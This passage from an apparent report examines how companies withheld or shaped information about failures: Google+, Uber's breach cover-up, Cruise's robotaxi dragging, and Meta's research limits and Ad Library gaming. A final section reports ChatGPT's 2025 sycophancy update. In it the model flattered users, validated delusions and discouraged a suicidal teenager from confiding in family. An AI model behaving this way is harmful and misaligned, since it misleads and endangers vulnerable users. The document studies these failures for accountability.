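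Rhode Island sued three days after the Journal's story. A district judge dismissed the case, but in June 2021 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit revived the claims about the two quarterly reports. The judges reasoned that a company misleads investors if it warns that something could go wrong when it knows it already has. Alphabet had argued that it fixed the bug before filing either report, that the bug exposed no financial or medical data, and that revenue kept growing. Judge Ikuta answered that Google's business depended on trust, and that fixing the software did not undo three years of exposure or address the other weaknesses described in the memo. The court rejected claims about ten other statements, many of them general assurances about privacy that it considered too vague to mislead investors.

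To win, shareholders must show that a reasonable investor would have cared about the missing information, and the court counted it against Google that its own staff had predicted serious consequences. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, also advises companies to consider reputational harm and possible investigations when they judge how important a security incident is. A forecast that the public will react badly can therefore become evidence that the company should have disclosed the problem. Companies might respond by disclosing sooner, but they might also stop putting such forecasts in writing.

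The appeal judges were deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue, so they had to take the shareholders' factual claims as true. On that basis, they found a strong inference that Alphabet had stayed silent on purpose, to avoid or delay scrutiny, criticism and a loss of confidence. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alphabet's appeal in March 2022 (Reuters, *U.S. Supreme Court spurns Google bid to avoid shareholder lawsuit*, 2022). In February 2024 Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million to settle the case, without admitting wrongdoing. Since there was no trial, no court established why Google kept quiet. The memo's forecast is documented, but the claim that it was the reason remains an allegation, though the timing and the memo's wording make it a strong one.

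### Uber

In 2014 a hacker found an access key to Uber's cloud storage in code posted publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and used the key to download data on tens of thousands of drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, then opened an inquiry into Uber's data security and what the company had told people about it.

Uber hired Joe Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor of computer crime, as chief security officer in 2015. He became closely involved in the company's response to the FTC's inquiry, and on 4 November 2016 he testified under oath to the FTC about subjects including the storage of access keys. Ten days later, hackers emailed him to say that they had broken in.

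The hackers had got into Uber's private GitHub account, found the same type of key, and used it to download the names and licence numbers of about 600,000 drivers. They took the personal details of 57 million people in total, according to *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*, a news report reposted by the blogger Dissent (2025). Some of the data was unencrypted, although Uber had told the FTC that it encrypted such data.

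Uber's security team noted in a running log of its response that Sullivan had just testified on "this specific topic" and that the news might "play very badly based on previous assertions". A witness at Sullivan's trial explained that Uber had made those assertions to the FTC. Google's staff had worried about several audiences, but the most important audience for Uber was the FTC, which had recently heard Sullivan testify under oath.

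Uber already had a bug bounty programme, which paid outside researchers for reporting security flaws. Craig Clark, a lawyer on Sullivan's team, testified that Sullivan asked how the breach could be made to fit the programme. It normally paid no more than $10,000, but Uber paid these hackers $100,000. In return, they promised to delete the data and signed a non-disclosure agreement that described the break-in as research and stated that they had not taken or stored any data. Clark testified that the statement about the data was Sullivan's idea, and that Sullivan said it would stay after Clark pointed out that it was wrong.

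Sullivan told Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, that the hackers had signed nondisclosure agreements. He did not tell the company's general counsel, but he told other employees that he had. Judge M. Margaret McKeown (2025) records in *USA v. Sullivan* that Sullivan also approved new statements telling the FTC that the stored data was encrypted.

Uber kept the breach secret for about a year. In the autumn of 2017 it appointed a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. Sullivan told him about the incident but claimed that the hackers had downloaded nothing, and left out the size of the breach and how much Uber had paid. When Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, he fired Sullivan and announced the breach.

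The FTC withdrew its acceptance of a settlement with Uber and prepared another with more reporting requirements. In 2018 Uber agreed to pay $148 million to the American states and the District of Columbia over its delay in disclosing the breach. In 2022, in an agreement that spared it from prosecution, it admitted that its staff had failed to report the breach to the FTC.

A jury convicted Sullivan that year of obstructing the FTC's inquiry and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing of a serious crime and concealing it. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2026) quotes the judge's remark that the effort to conceal the breach had been "very successful". The judge also warned that the next defendant in a similar case would go to prison, even one with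 "the character of Pope Francis".

Sullivan's defence was that the agreement had retroactively authorised the break-in as research, so there was no crime to report. This had some support at trial, where Clark testified to having advised the team that it could properly treat the incident as a bug bounty if it secured the data, confirmed that nobody had passed it on and obtained a non-disclosure agreement. Clark believed that the team had met these conditions. Getting the data deleted may also have protected the drivers, but they could not take their own precautions because nobody told them that their licence numbers had been stolen.

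The Ninth Circuit rejected the defence in March 2025. McKeown wrote that permission must exist at the time of access, and that an agreement meant to legalise the break-in would have described it accurately. She also thought that allowing permission after the fact would encourage extortion, because hackers could steal data and then demand to be treated as researchers.

Sullivan also argued that the jury should have been told to consider whether he personally had a duty to inform the FTC. The court found that leaving out this instruction, even if it was a mistake, made no difference, because neither Sullivan nor the government disputed that Uber had such a duty, and anyone who deliberately causes a company to break its duty can also be guilty. The court refused to rehear the case in November 2025, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) for 29 June shows that the justices declined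 to hear it.

The evidence of motive is stronger than in the Google case because it includes sworn testimony and a verdict. The verdict establishes that Sullivan meant to obstruct the FTC, which is not quite the same as meaning to protect Uber's image. The best evidence for the second motive is a former Uber lawyer's testimony that Sullivan had described the payment as "essentially to avoid the potential embarrassment to the company". Prosecutors maintained in their 2026 brief that obstruction was the "sole purpose". Sullivan may have had both aims, since keeping the breach out of the news would also have kept it from the FTC.

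### Cruise

On the night of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise driverless taxi, which also hit her. The taxi's software wrongly classified this as a side collision, so the taxi tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop, and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it. She was seriously injured. The Nissan's driver fled.

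Some early news reports wrongly blamed Cruise for the first collision. The company replied with a press statement and showed journalists a video that ended just before its own car struck the pedestrian. Cruise maintains that its employees did not yet know about the dragging when they issued the statement and began showing the video.

By the next morning, Cruise employees knew about the dragging. The fullest account is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its regulators. Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. It found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October, including some of the people who gave the briefings.

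Cruise held several of these briefings that day, including for the San Francisco mayor's office, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had licensed the driverless cars. According to Quinn Emanuel, staff planned to play a 45-second video that included the dragging, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise told them what it showed.

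Other officials learned more. Cruise employees said they had played the whole video without trouble for the city's police, fire and transport departments and had discussed the dragging with them. NHTSA received a copy within hours of its meeting. The DMV, however, complained that it had seen only part of the crash and had learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played or tried to play the full video at each briefing, but a forensic review could not establish which version the DMV saw.

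Cruise never told reporters about the dragging and kept giving them an incomplete account even after it had the full video. Its leaders told Quinn Emanuel they believed they owed the media less than they owed regulators.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars. Cruise then stopped driving nationwide, recalled its software and cut many jobs. Its chief executive, chief product officer and head of communications left, as did nine other people, including leaders of the legal, government affairs and safety teams.

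The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote that Cruise's leaders had been "fixated" on correcting inaccurate reports that their car had caused the accident. They described the Nissan's role but left out what their own car did next. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found that the evidence did not establish that anyone had intended to mislead officials. Cruise accepted these conclusions and said it was "profoundly remorseful".

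Cruise's own lawyers therefore documented the company's concern for its image, but no forecast like the one in Google's memo has emerged. Cruise's leaders were reacting to news coverage that had already begun, and their complaint about it was fair, because early reports were wrong about who hit the pedestrian first.

It is harder to decide whether they also meant to hide the dragging. They gave NHTSA a video of it and discussed it openly with the police, which would have been foolish if they planned to hide it. But an internet fault cannot explain why staff who knew about the dragging and saw the video freeze didn't describe the missing seconds, which they could have done in one sentence. The company also kept giving reporters a shortened account long after the confusion of the first night.

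Quinn Emanuel had an interest in the outcome because Cruise and GM were its clients, and it interviewed none of the officials who said they had been misled. Bryant Walker Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noted that the firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but reported nothing about GM's. GM hoped that admitting the failings would help get its cars back on the road (Welch 2024, *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*). A finding of incompetence rather than deceit was useful to a company under investigation by the Justice Department and the SEC, and several of the leaders responsible had already left.

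Later penalties made an innocent explanation less plausible. Cruise paid $112,500 to settle the Public Utilities Commission's case. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million because its first written reports on the crash had left out the dragging, though Bryant Walker Smith notes that the company mentioned the dragging in its 30-day report. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

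The evidence best supports the view that some people at Cruise deliberately left out the dragging where it would do the most damage, and that there was no single plan to hide it from everyone. Quinn Emanuel's finding of muddle and poor judgement is believable for the meetings of 3 October. Neither that finding nor a connection fault explains the omission from the written report, which Cruise later admitted was false.

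The three payments totaled about $2.1 million, a small loss compared with losing the permit. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money the business would need.

### Whether the law required a report

Google had no clear legal duty to tell its users about the flaw. American states require companies to report certain data breaches, but these laws mostly cover the theft of specified data, such as licence or bank account numbers. The European Union's rule that companies must report a breach within 72 hours took effect in May 2018, about two months after Google fixed the bug. Google could therefore use its own criteria to decide whether to notify users.

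It did have a duty not to mislead investors, so the $350 million settlement went to shareholders. The people whose profiles had been exposed brought a separate case, which Google settled for $7.5 million. Even the duty to investors was narrow, because securities law does not require a company to reveal everything investors might want to know. The Ninth Circuit allowed the claims over the quarterly reports, which contained the words "no material changes", but rejected claims over two earnings calls in which Alphabet had referred to the same list of risks without that assurance.

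Uber did have a duty to tell the FTC, yet it kept the breach secret for longer than Google had kept its flaw. The duty made the consequences of being caught much worse, which should make silence less attractive if only the risk of exposure counts. But the open inquiry also gave Uber more to lose by disclosing, because Sullivan would have had to correct testimony he had given only days earlier. The duty mattered most after the secret came out, when it allowed prosecutors to treat the concealment as a crime and charge Sullivan, who had arranged it.

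Cruise had to report the crash to NHTSA within a day and send further reports after 10 and 30 days. It also answered to two state regulators, and the agencies compared what they had heard. The dragging became public after about three weeks, compared with six months for the Google+ flaw and a year for the Uber breach. The reporting rules probably explain only part of the faster disclosure, because police and firefighters had attended the crash and an injured woman was in hospital. A software flaw or a stolen database has no such witnesses, and many AI failures would be just as hard for outsiders to see.

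The rules also gave prosecutors a written document to check against the facts. They protected the public less directly. Cruise's leaders were largely right that they owed the press less, since both federal penalties were for what the company had told the government, not for the shortened video it had shown reporters. AI incident-reporting laws have the same limit, because they generally require a report to a government office.

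## Meta: which harms were studied and which scam adverts were removed

Google, Uber and Cruise each knew of a particular failure and had to decide whom to tell. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and also builds AI models, has faced choices at an earlier stage, about which harms its researchers should study and which scam adverts its staff should look for first. Emails from a lawsuit, testimony by former employees and leaked documents describe how the expected reactions of reporters and regulators influenced those choices.

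### Zuckerberg's email about Apple

On 14 September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published findings from Meta's research on Instagram, which the whistleblower Frances Haugen had leaked. In that research, 32% of teenage girls said that Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies. The next day Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wrote to senior colleagues that he was considering "whether we should change our approach to research and analytics around social issues".

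The email became public early in 2026, after New Mexico's attorney general obtained it for a lawsuit against Meta. The Verge published long extracts in an article that survives in a repost, Digitpatrox's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*. In the email, Zuckerberg compared Meta with its peers. Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff", he wrote, and as far as he knew it had nobody reviewing content and no way to report abuse in iMessage. He reasoned that Apple had never accumulated awkward studies because it treated people's conduct as their own responsibility. "This has worked surprisingly well for them," he added. He thought YouTube was deliberately ignoring such problems, and that Twitter and Snap might not have the resources to research them. He also complained that Meta looked as if it had more child sexual abuse material than other companies because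 it reported more.

Zuckerberg thought Meta deserved praise for the research, and that journalists unfairly used the findings to argue that the company was not doing enough. He did not propose ending the research. His comparison with Apple was weak. 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* points out that Apple does not run a social network, so it has less reason to study how one affects teenagers.

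Zuckerberg's argument about incentives was stronger. In Dye's model, a company can hide more bad evidence when outsiders think it probably has no evidence. People who believe that Apple never studied a harm learn nothing from its silence about that harm. After Haugen's leak, it was widely known that Meta employed researchers to measure such harms, so its silence suggested that they had found something bad. Meta's studies could also leak, which worried Zuckerberg a good deal. But if he was right that Apple had not studied these harms, Apple had no evidence to hide.

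At least two of the executives who replied wanted to carry on. Javier Olivan, then a vice president, called this "the responsible thing to do", but suggested limiting the work to problems that clearly correlated with use of Meta's products. David Ginsberg, another vice president, largely agreed. A few days later Guy Rosen, who led the company's work against harmful content, circulated a range of options with the advantages and drawbacks of each. The mildest was to move the teams that studied sensitive subjects into one central group, which would make it easier to control who saw their material. The most drastic was to disband those teams and hire outsiders when the company needed a study.

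The executives recommended centralising and planned to announce it shortly after Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified to Congress. Mosseri objected that the news would leak and "make it look like I was hiding something". This concern about bad publicity led Meta to announce the change before he testified.

The reorganisation affected about 50 researchers, according to The Star's *Meta reorganises research department amid scrutiny over findings* (2021). Pratiti Raychoudhury, Meta's head of research, said it would help people from different parts of the company collaborate. That may well be true, but the emails show that executives also wanted tighter control of the results. Meta had already introduced other controls. That November, The Verge reported, in an article copied by The Verge Today as *Meta facebook leak lockdown* (2021), that ten of the 70 talks approved for an internal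 research summit had to pass a second, stricter review to reduce the risk of leaks. Senior leaders also made some research circulate more slowly inside the company, so colleagues who might have acted on a finding could have learned of it later.

The emails show that fear of leaks and hostile coverage led Meta to reconsider its research, but they do not show that it then did less research. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told The Verge that the company was proud of its "transparent, industry-leading research" and had used it to make improvements such as teen accounts with built-in protections.

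### The virtual-reality researchers

In September 2025 six current and former Meta researchers sent a disclosure to Congress, the SEC and the FTC, according to Whistleblower Aid (2025), which represented them. AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) summarises their central allegation that, after the 2021 leak, Meta's lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed sensitive studies to give the company "plausible deniability" about harm to young users. Most of the public argument concerned Meta's virtual-reality headsets.

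Two of the six testified to a Senate subcommittee and then answered written questions. *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (Sattizahn, 2025) describes lawyers reviewing research on sensitive subjects at every stage. They refused some studies because having the data would be "risky" for Meta, and ruled out analyses that might make a product look harmful. They also decided who inside the company could read the reports. Sattizahn says that when researchers objected, the lawyers warned them of "negative outcomes" if they did not comply.

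One dispute concerns an interview in Germany, in which a mother and her elder son talked to researchers about a younger son, who was under 13. According to Sattizahn, the interview produced information about sexual harm to the child, and Meta had it erased as "too risky". Meta neither confirmed nor denied this, but said that privacy law requires it to delete information from children under 13 if it lacks a parent's verifiable consent. Sattizahn replied that the mother had consented, and that the researchers had neither questioned the child nor recorded anything that could identify him. If the notes could have identified him, Meta had a stronger legal case for limiting what it kept, but outsiders cannot check whether they could without seeing them. In either case, Meta could have deleted personal details and still kept a record of what had happened.

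Cayce Savage, who led Meta's research on young people in virtual reality, says in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (2025) that the company's lawyers never allowed research with children under 13, even while managers were preparing to lower the minimum age for the headsets from 13 to 10. Savage resorted to reading public app reviews for evidence of what was happening to children. Meta approved Project Horton, a study of how to establish users' ages, but did not carry it out. The company said that it was already developing parental controls and a scheme asking users to confirm their birth dates. Savage answers that the parental tools were already on the market when Meta approved the study, and that the study was proposed because of false birth dates.

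According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Meta spokeswoman Dani Lever said the overall account rested on "a few examples stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative", and that Meta had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues at its virtual-reality division since early 2022. The company also said it had no blanket ban on research about under-13s, and that its lawyers gave advice but never edited results.

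The figure of 180 approved studies does little to resolve the dispute. Sattizahn says that the six whistleblowers carried out many of those studies themselves, and Savage cites Project Horton as proof that an approved study does not always take place. The total also doesn't show which questions were removed beforehand. Meta's reply does rebut the broadest reading of the complaint, that the company had stopped all safety research, but the researchers never claimed this.

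The claim about motive remains an allegation, though a strong one. It comes from named people describing their own work, and all six supported the disclosure with sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents. According to one internal document that Savage quotes, Meta had to balance its "culture of openness" against the risks of "conducting and sharing research on sensitive topics and populations". Meta says the changes were meant to make research more accurate and more useful to product teams, but Savage recalls a company lawyer saying they were meant to "mitigate risk" to Meta. Researchers and managers at Google and OpenAI have had similar arguments about whether a review improves a paper or controls its conclusions.

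### The New Mexico verdict

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, alleging that it had failed to disclose what it knew about addiction and child sexual exploitation on its platforms. According to Lee (2026) in *'That's not what we're trying to do'*, Meta's lawyers answered that the company does disclose risks and tries to remove harmful material, but admitted that some gets through. In a recorded deposition, Zuckerberg disputed the word "addictive" but conceded that he had once set goals for how much time teenagers spent on the platform. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg downplays Meta's own research in New Mexico child safety trial* reports that Meta publicly complained of "cherry-picked quotes".

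On 24 March 2026 the jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law. The jury agreed that the company had made false or misleading statements and had hidden what it knew, according to Fortune (2026). The size of the penalty depended on non-disclosure, since the judge had told jurors to count the people under 18 who used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had.

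According to KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026), the jury settled on 37,500 users and two kinds of violation. The resulting 75,000 violations, at the maximum of $5,000 each, came to $375 million. The state had asked for more than $2 billion, based on all 207,800 of Meta's monthly teenage users in New Mexico. The Durango Herald put Meta's value at about $1.5 trillion, so the penalty was roughly 0.025% of it, and the shares rose after the verdict. The prospect of thousands of similar lawsuits is probably a greater deterrent than this payment.

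Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard a second phase without a jury and ruled on 6 August. His judgment, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (First Judicial District Court of New Mexico, 2026), declared Meta's platforms a public nuisance that had substantially contributed to a mental health crisis among the state's young people. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for prevention and treatment. He also acknowledged that other companies shared responsibility, that social media has benefits, and that Meta had improved its protections for teenagers during the case.

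Much of the evidence had come from Meta's own researchers. An internal document from 2019 reported that teenagers owned 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to adults it had classed as groomers. A 2022 presentation reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram weekly showed signs of problematic use. A company that had never run these studies would have been harder to sue for hiding what it knew. The verdict punished non-disclosure, but it may also have given other executives a reason to do less research into harms.

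Meta argued that it already published the "prevalence" of material that broke its rules. The judge found these reports inadequate. They were hard to reach, with no direct link from the company's home page, and an expert witness testified that they measured what Meta's systems could detect instead of what users experienced. Such a figure can fall because there is less abuse or because the company is finding less of it. Zuckerberg had complained about a related problem, that reporting more abuse made Meta look worse.

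Some of the judge's orders require disclosure. For five years, Meta must regularly show its New Mexico users notices that link to its safety information, weekly for those under 18, and it must file public progress reports with the court twice a year. It must also keep its data library open to outside researchers. University review boards will decide which researchers qualify and which projects have merit, so Meta will lose some of its control over which harms are studied. The judge refused to appoint a child safety monitor because the state had been too vague about what the monitor would measure.

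Meta was ordered to pay nearly $942 million in total across the two rulings, according to Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M*. It disagreed with both and said it would appeal. It maintains that it has been open about how hard it is to find and remove harmful content. The rulings support the claim that Meta told the public less than it knew. They do not establish that it did so out of concern for its image, and the prosecutors argued that it had put profit before safety.

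### Scam adverts in Japan

A company can also influence what outsiders find when they check for themselves. A Reuters investigation from December 2025, republished in full by the insurance trade publication Carrier Management, described internal Meta documents from the previous four years. In 2024 scam adverts flooded Facebook and Instagram in Japan, many with fake celebrity endorsements made with AI. Meta feared that the government would force it to verify every advertiser's identity.

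Since 2018 Meta has run a public database called the Ad Library, where anyone can search the adverts on its platforms by keyword. Staff realised that Japanese regulators were using it as a "simple test" of how well the company was dealing with scams. The staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan most often used to find fraudulent adverts. They then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted whatever looked fraudulent, both from the library and from the platforms.

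According to the documents, the work targeted "prevalence perception", meaning how common scams appeared to be. Staff wanted problem adverts to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Within a few months they reported finding fewer than 100 such adverts in a week, and none in the last four days. A senior legislator told a Japanese news outlet that fraudulent adverts were already decreasing, and Japan did not impose the verification rule.

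Meta made the method part of a "general global playbook" for use in markets including the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and Thailand. Staff compiled keyword lists for each country to imitate what its regulators might type. They also made the library show only active adverts by default, which hid those Meta had already blocked. Meta's systems also began rechecking every advert that appeared in a search. Managers considered removing keyword search but feared that regulators would object.

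The rest of the playbook was about delaying compulsory advertiser verification. A year before an expected law, Meta would offer a voluntary scheme and ask the regulator to let it run. Six months later, it would verify only "new and risky" advertisers. If a country still made verification compulsory, staff were to ask for an extension.

Staff estimated that verifying all advertisers would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking those who failed or refused verification could lose Meta up to 4.8% of its revenue, or about $7.9 billion a year based on its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. According to the documents, Meta could introduce verification in any country in less than six weeks. In late 2024, policy staff proposed that Meta voluntarily verify advertisers everywhere, partly to improve its position with lawmakers. The leadership cancelled the announcement in 2025, for reasons not given in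 the documents.

Meta's motive is better documented for the scam adverts than for the dispute over research, because staff wrote that they were managing perceptions. Reputation seems to have mattered mainly as a way to protect revenue, since regulators who saw few scams had less reason to demand an expensive rule. Staff also counted a better reputation as a success in itself. After an anti-scam conference in London in March 2025, a project manager noted with satisfaction that speakers had "rarely called out" Meta, though they had repeatedly criticised it before. This evidence consists of extracts that Reuters chose from documents it has not published in full, and Reuters could not determine whether Zuckerberg had seen the briefing notes prepared for him.

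### When a cleaner library means a cleaner platform

Andy Stone told Reuters that removing scams was not misleading. He said staff deleted the adverts from the whole system, so fewer scams in the library "means there are fewer scam ads on the platform". That is literally true, and the deletions probably spared some people in Japan from fraud, but the size of the reduction is what matters.

Suppose 10,000 scam adverts are running in a country and the regulators' usual searches would find 500 of them. If staff run those searches first and delete all 500, the regulators see a fall of 100%, while the number of scam adverts has fallen by 5%. More generally, if the searches reach a share *s* of all scam adverts and staff delete a share *r* of those, the regulators see a fall of *r* and the true fall is *s* × *r*. The regulators see the true fall only if their searches reach every scam advert, or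 if staff remove the others at the same rate.

The clean-up could do more good than this if Meta used each advert to find others. If each of the 500 came from a different fraudster running 20 adverts, banning those fraudsters would remove all 10,000. Staff could also use the deleted adverts to improve the automatic filters. But the benefit of each ban may not last long. According to the Reuters investigation, a banned advertiser can return with a new email address and a made-up name, because Meta does not check the identity of most advertisers.

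The Ad Library searches were a poor test because Meta could predict them from the terms people were using. Once staff had cleaned up the results for those terms, the searches no longer measured how common scams were. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the practice "regulatory theater". A regulator could avoid the problem by inspecting adverts drawn at random. Meta could not know in advance which ones the regulator would pick, so it could do well only by removing scams everywhere.

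Stone also cited a 50% fall in users' reports of scams over the past year. This supports Meta's case better than the library does, because users report the adverts they come across and staff cannot predict which those will be. However, the figure is Meta's own, covers the whole world, and does not show how much the searches in Japan contributed. Stone said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside other measures, and he denied that Meta had tried to stall regulation.

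Even a real improvement in one country may overstate the improvement overall. When Taiwan and Singapore made verification compulsory, Meta's tests showed an immediate fall in scam adverts of up to 29%. Its algorithms then showed the blocked adverts more often to people in other countries. According to one internal document, the revenue had been "redistributed/rerouted", and "[t]his would go for harm as well". A Taiwanese regulator who counted only local scams would have missed the harm to people elsewhere.

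### Extra review for prominent accounts

Meta's cross-check programme also added a further review before the company acted against posts by certain prominent users. Meta says in *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) that it built the system to prevent over-enforcement, meaning the removal of posts that break no rule. Reporters will notice if Meta wrongly deletes a head of state's post, which would embarrass the company, but an ordinary user whose post is wrongly deleted can usually complain only to Meta.

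The Wall Street Journal revealed the extent of the programme in September 2021. It quoted a confidential internal review from 2019 of how the company exempted favoured users from its rules. The reviewers had found the favouritism widespread and "not publicly defensible", and wrote, "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly", according to Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program*. Staff had warned the company about two years before the public found out. Days after the story appeared, the Oversight Board, an independent body funded by Meta to review its content decisions, said it would look into the matter. Meta formally asked for the board's advice a week later.

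*Meta's cross-check program*, the opinion the board published in December 2022, accepted that some kind of second review was reasonable. Meta was making about 100 million attempts to enforce its rules every day, and the board pointed out, in a passage quoted by TipRanks, that even 99% accuracy would leave a million mistakes a day. The difficulty was deciding which users Meta should try hardest to protect from those mistakes.

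Meta had told the board that cross-check served its human rights commitments, but the board concluded that the programme "appears more directly structured to satisfy business concerns", according to Shahid (2022) in *Oversight Board disapproves of Meta's preferential treatment to high-profile users*. It also found that the programme treated users unequally, delayed the removal of posts that broke the rules, and operated with little transparency. Delay is especially harmful with these accounts because their posts can reach many people before review. The board objected to leaving such content up "simply because the person who posted it is a business partner or celebrity", according to Bloomberg's *Meta's Oversight Board Criticizes 'Shortcomings' in Protection of VIP Accounts* (2022).

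The 2019 review documents that staff knew Meta's public account was wrong. The board inferred the business motive from how the programme worked, and was suitably cautious in using the word "appears". Meta thanked the board and said its changes would make cross-check "more effective, accountable and equitable".

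## ChatGPT's flattery fault: a problem fixed after users complained

Outsiders learned of Meta's research through leaks and lawsuits, but anyone using ChatGPT in April 2025 could see that it praised people excessively. OpenAI withdrew the update responsible within days and published two accounts of the mistake. ChatGPT also sometimes encouraged delusions and suicidal thoughts, a related and more dangerous problem that OpenAI took much longer to deal with.

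Sycophancy is a model's habit of agreeing with and flattering the user. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says sycophantic models tailor their answers to please human raters without improving the answers. This can do more harm than empty compliments. OpenAI said the April update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### How the update passed its tests

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains the model for such updates. The model writes answers, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", which measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

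For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. As a hypothetical example of how that can go wrong, suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the thumbs signal gives them 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80%, the honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If each signal counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.5 to 6.5. OpenAI believes its changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the effect worse.

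The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks. The automated tests generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers, who try each model by hand in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later said this was "the wrong call".

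*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said trial users had also been more likely to return to the new version daily. Daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team. In its own account, OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things it measures in trials, but attributes the decision only to positive signals from users.

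The two versions also differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's manner had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion happened outside the formal testing, but readers of OpenAI's account would not guess that staff were concerned enough about sycophancy to set up a channel for it.

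### Complaints and rollback

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users began complaining at once, and some baited the chatbot into ridiculous answers, which they posted on X and Reddit. When one user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began returning all users to an earlier version, which took about a day.

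OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first public account, followed on 29 April. It blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' doubts or the decision to overrule them. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, called it "relatively thin" and noted that several journalists were already looking into the story. The longer account came out on 2 May. Willison was delighted with it and compared it to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

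Both accounts described the restored version as more balanced. It was less sycophantic than the April update but still flattered users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written on X that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the restored version, from late March, was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not restore an even earlier version because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

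### The harm that continued

In March 2025 Altman and other leaders received many emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails put the new behaviour "on our radar". At the time, OpenAI searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for self-harm or psychological distress.

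The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began discussing suicide with the chatbot in March 2025 and took his own life in April. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from confiding in his family. The faulty update was in use for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of those conversations. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary on OpenAI's second account, also noted that people had been reporting reinforced delusions for some time before the update.

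In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5, which was less flattering and pushed back against delusions, and tried to retire GPT-4o. Users attached to the old model protested so strongly that the company quickly restored it for paying subscribers. In October OpenAI updated GPT-5 to recognise distress better. That month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition, telling staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo included a goal of raising daily users 5% by the end of the year.

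OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It said publicly that only about 0.1% of users still used the model each day. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, cites people briefed on the decision who said that officials had given another reason in internal meetings, that the model's potential for harm was hard to contain. Altman had already admitted on a livestream in October that GPT-4o was harming some users, but OpenAI gave the less awkward reason in its announcement. Staff worked on the wording in advance because they expected some users to be upset.

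### The October 2025 figures

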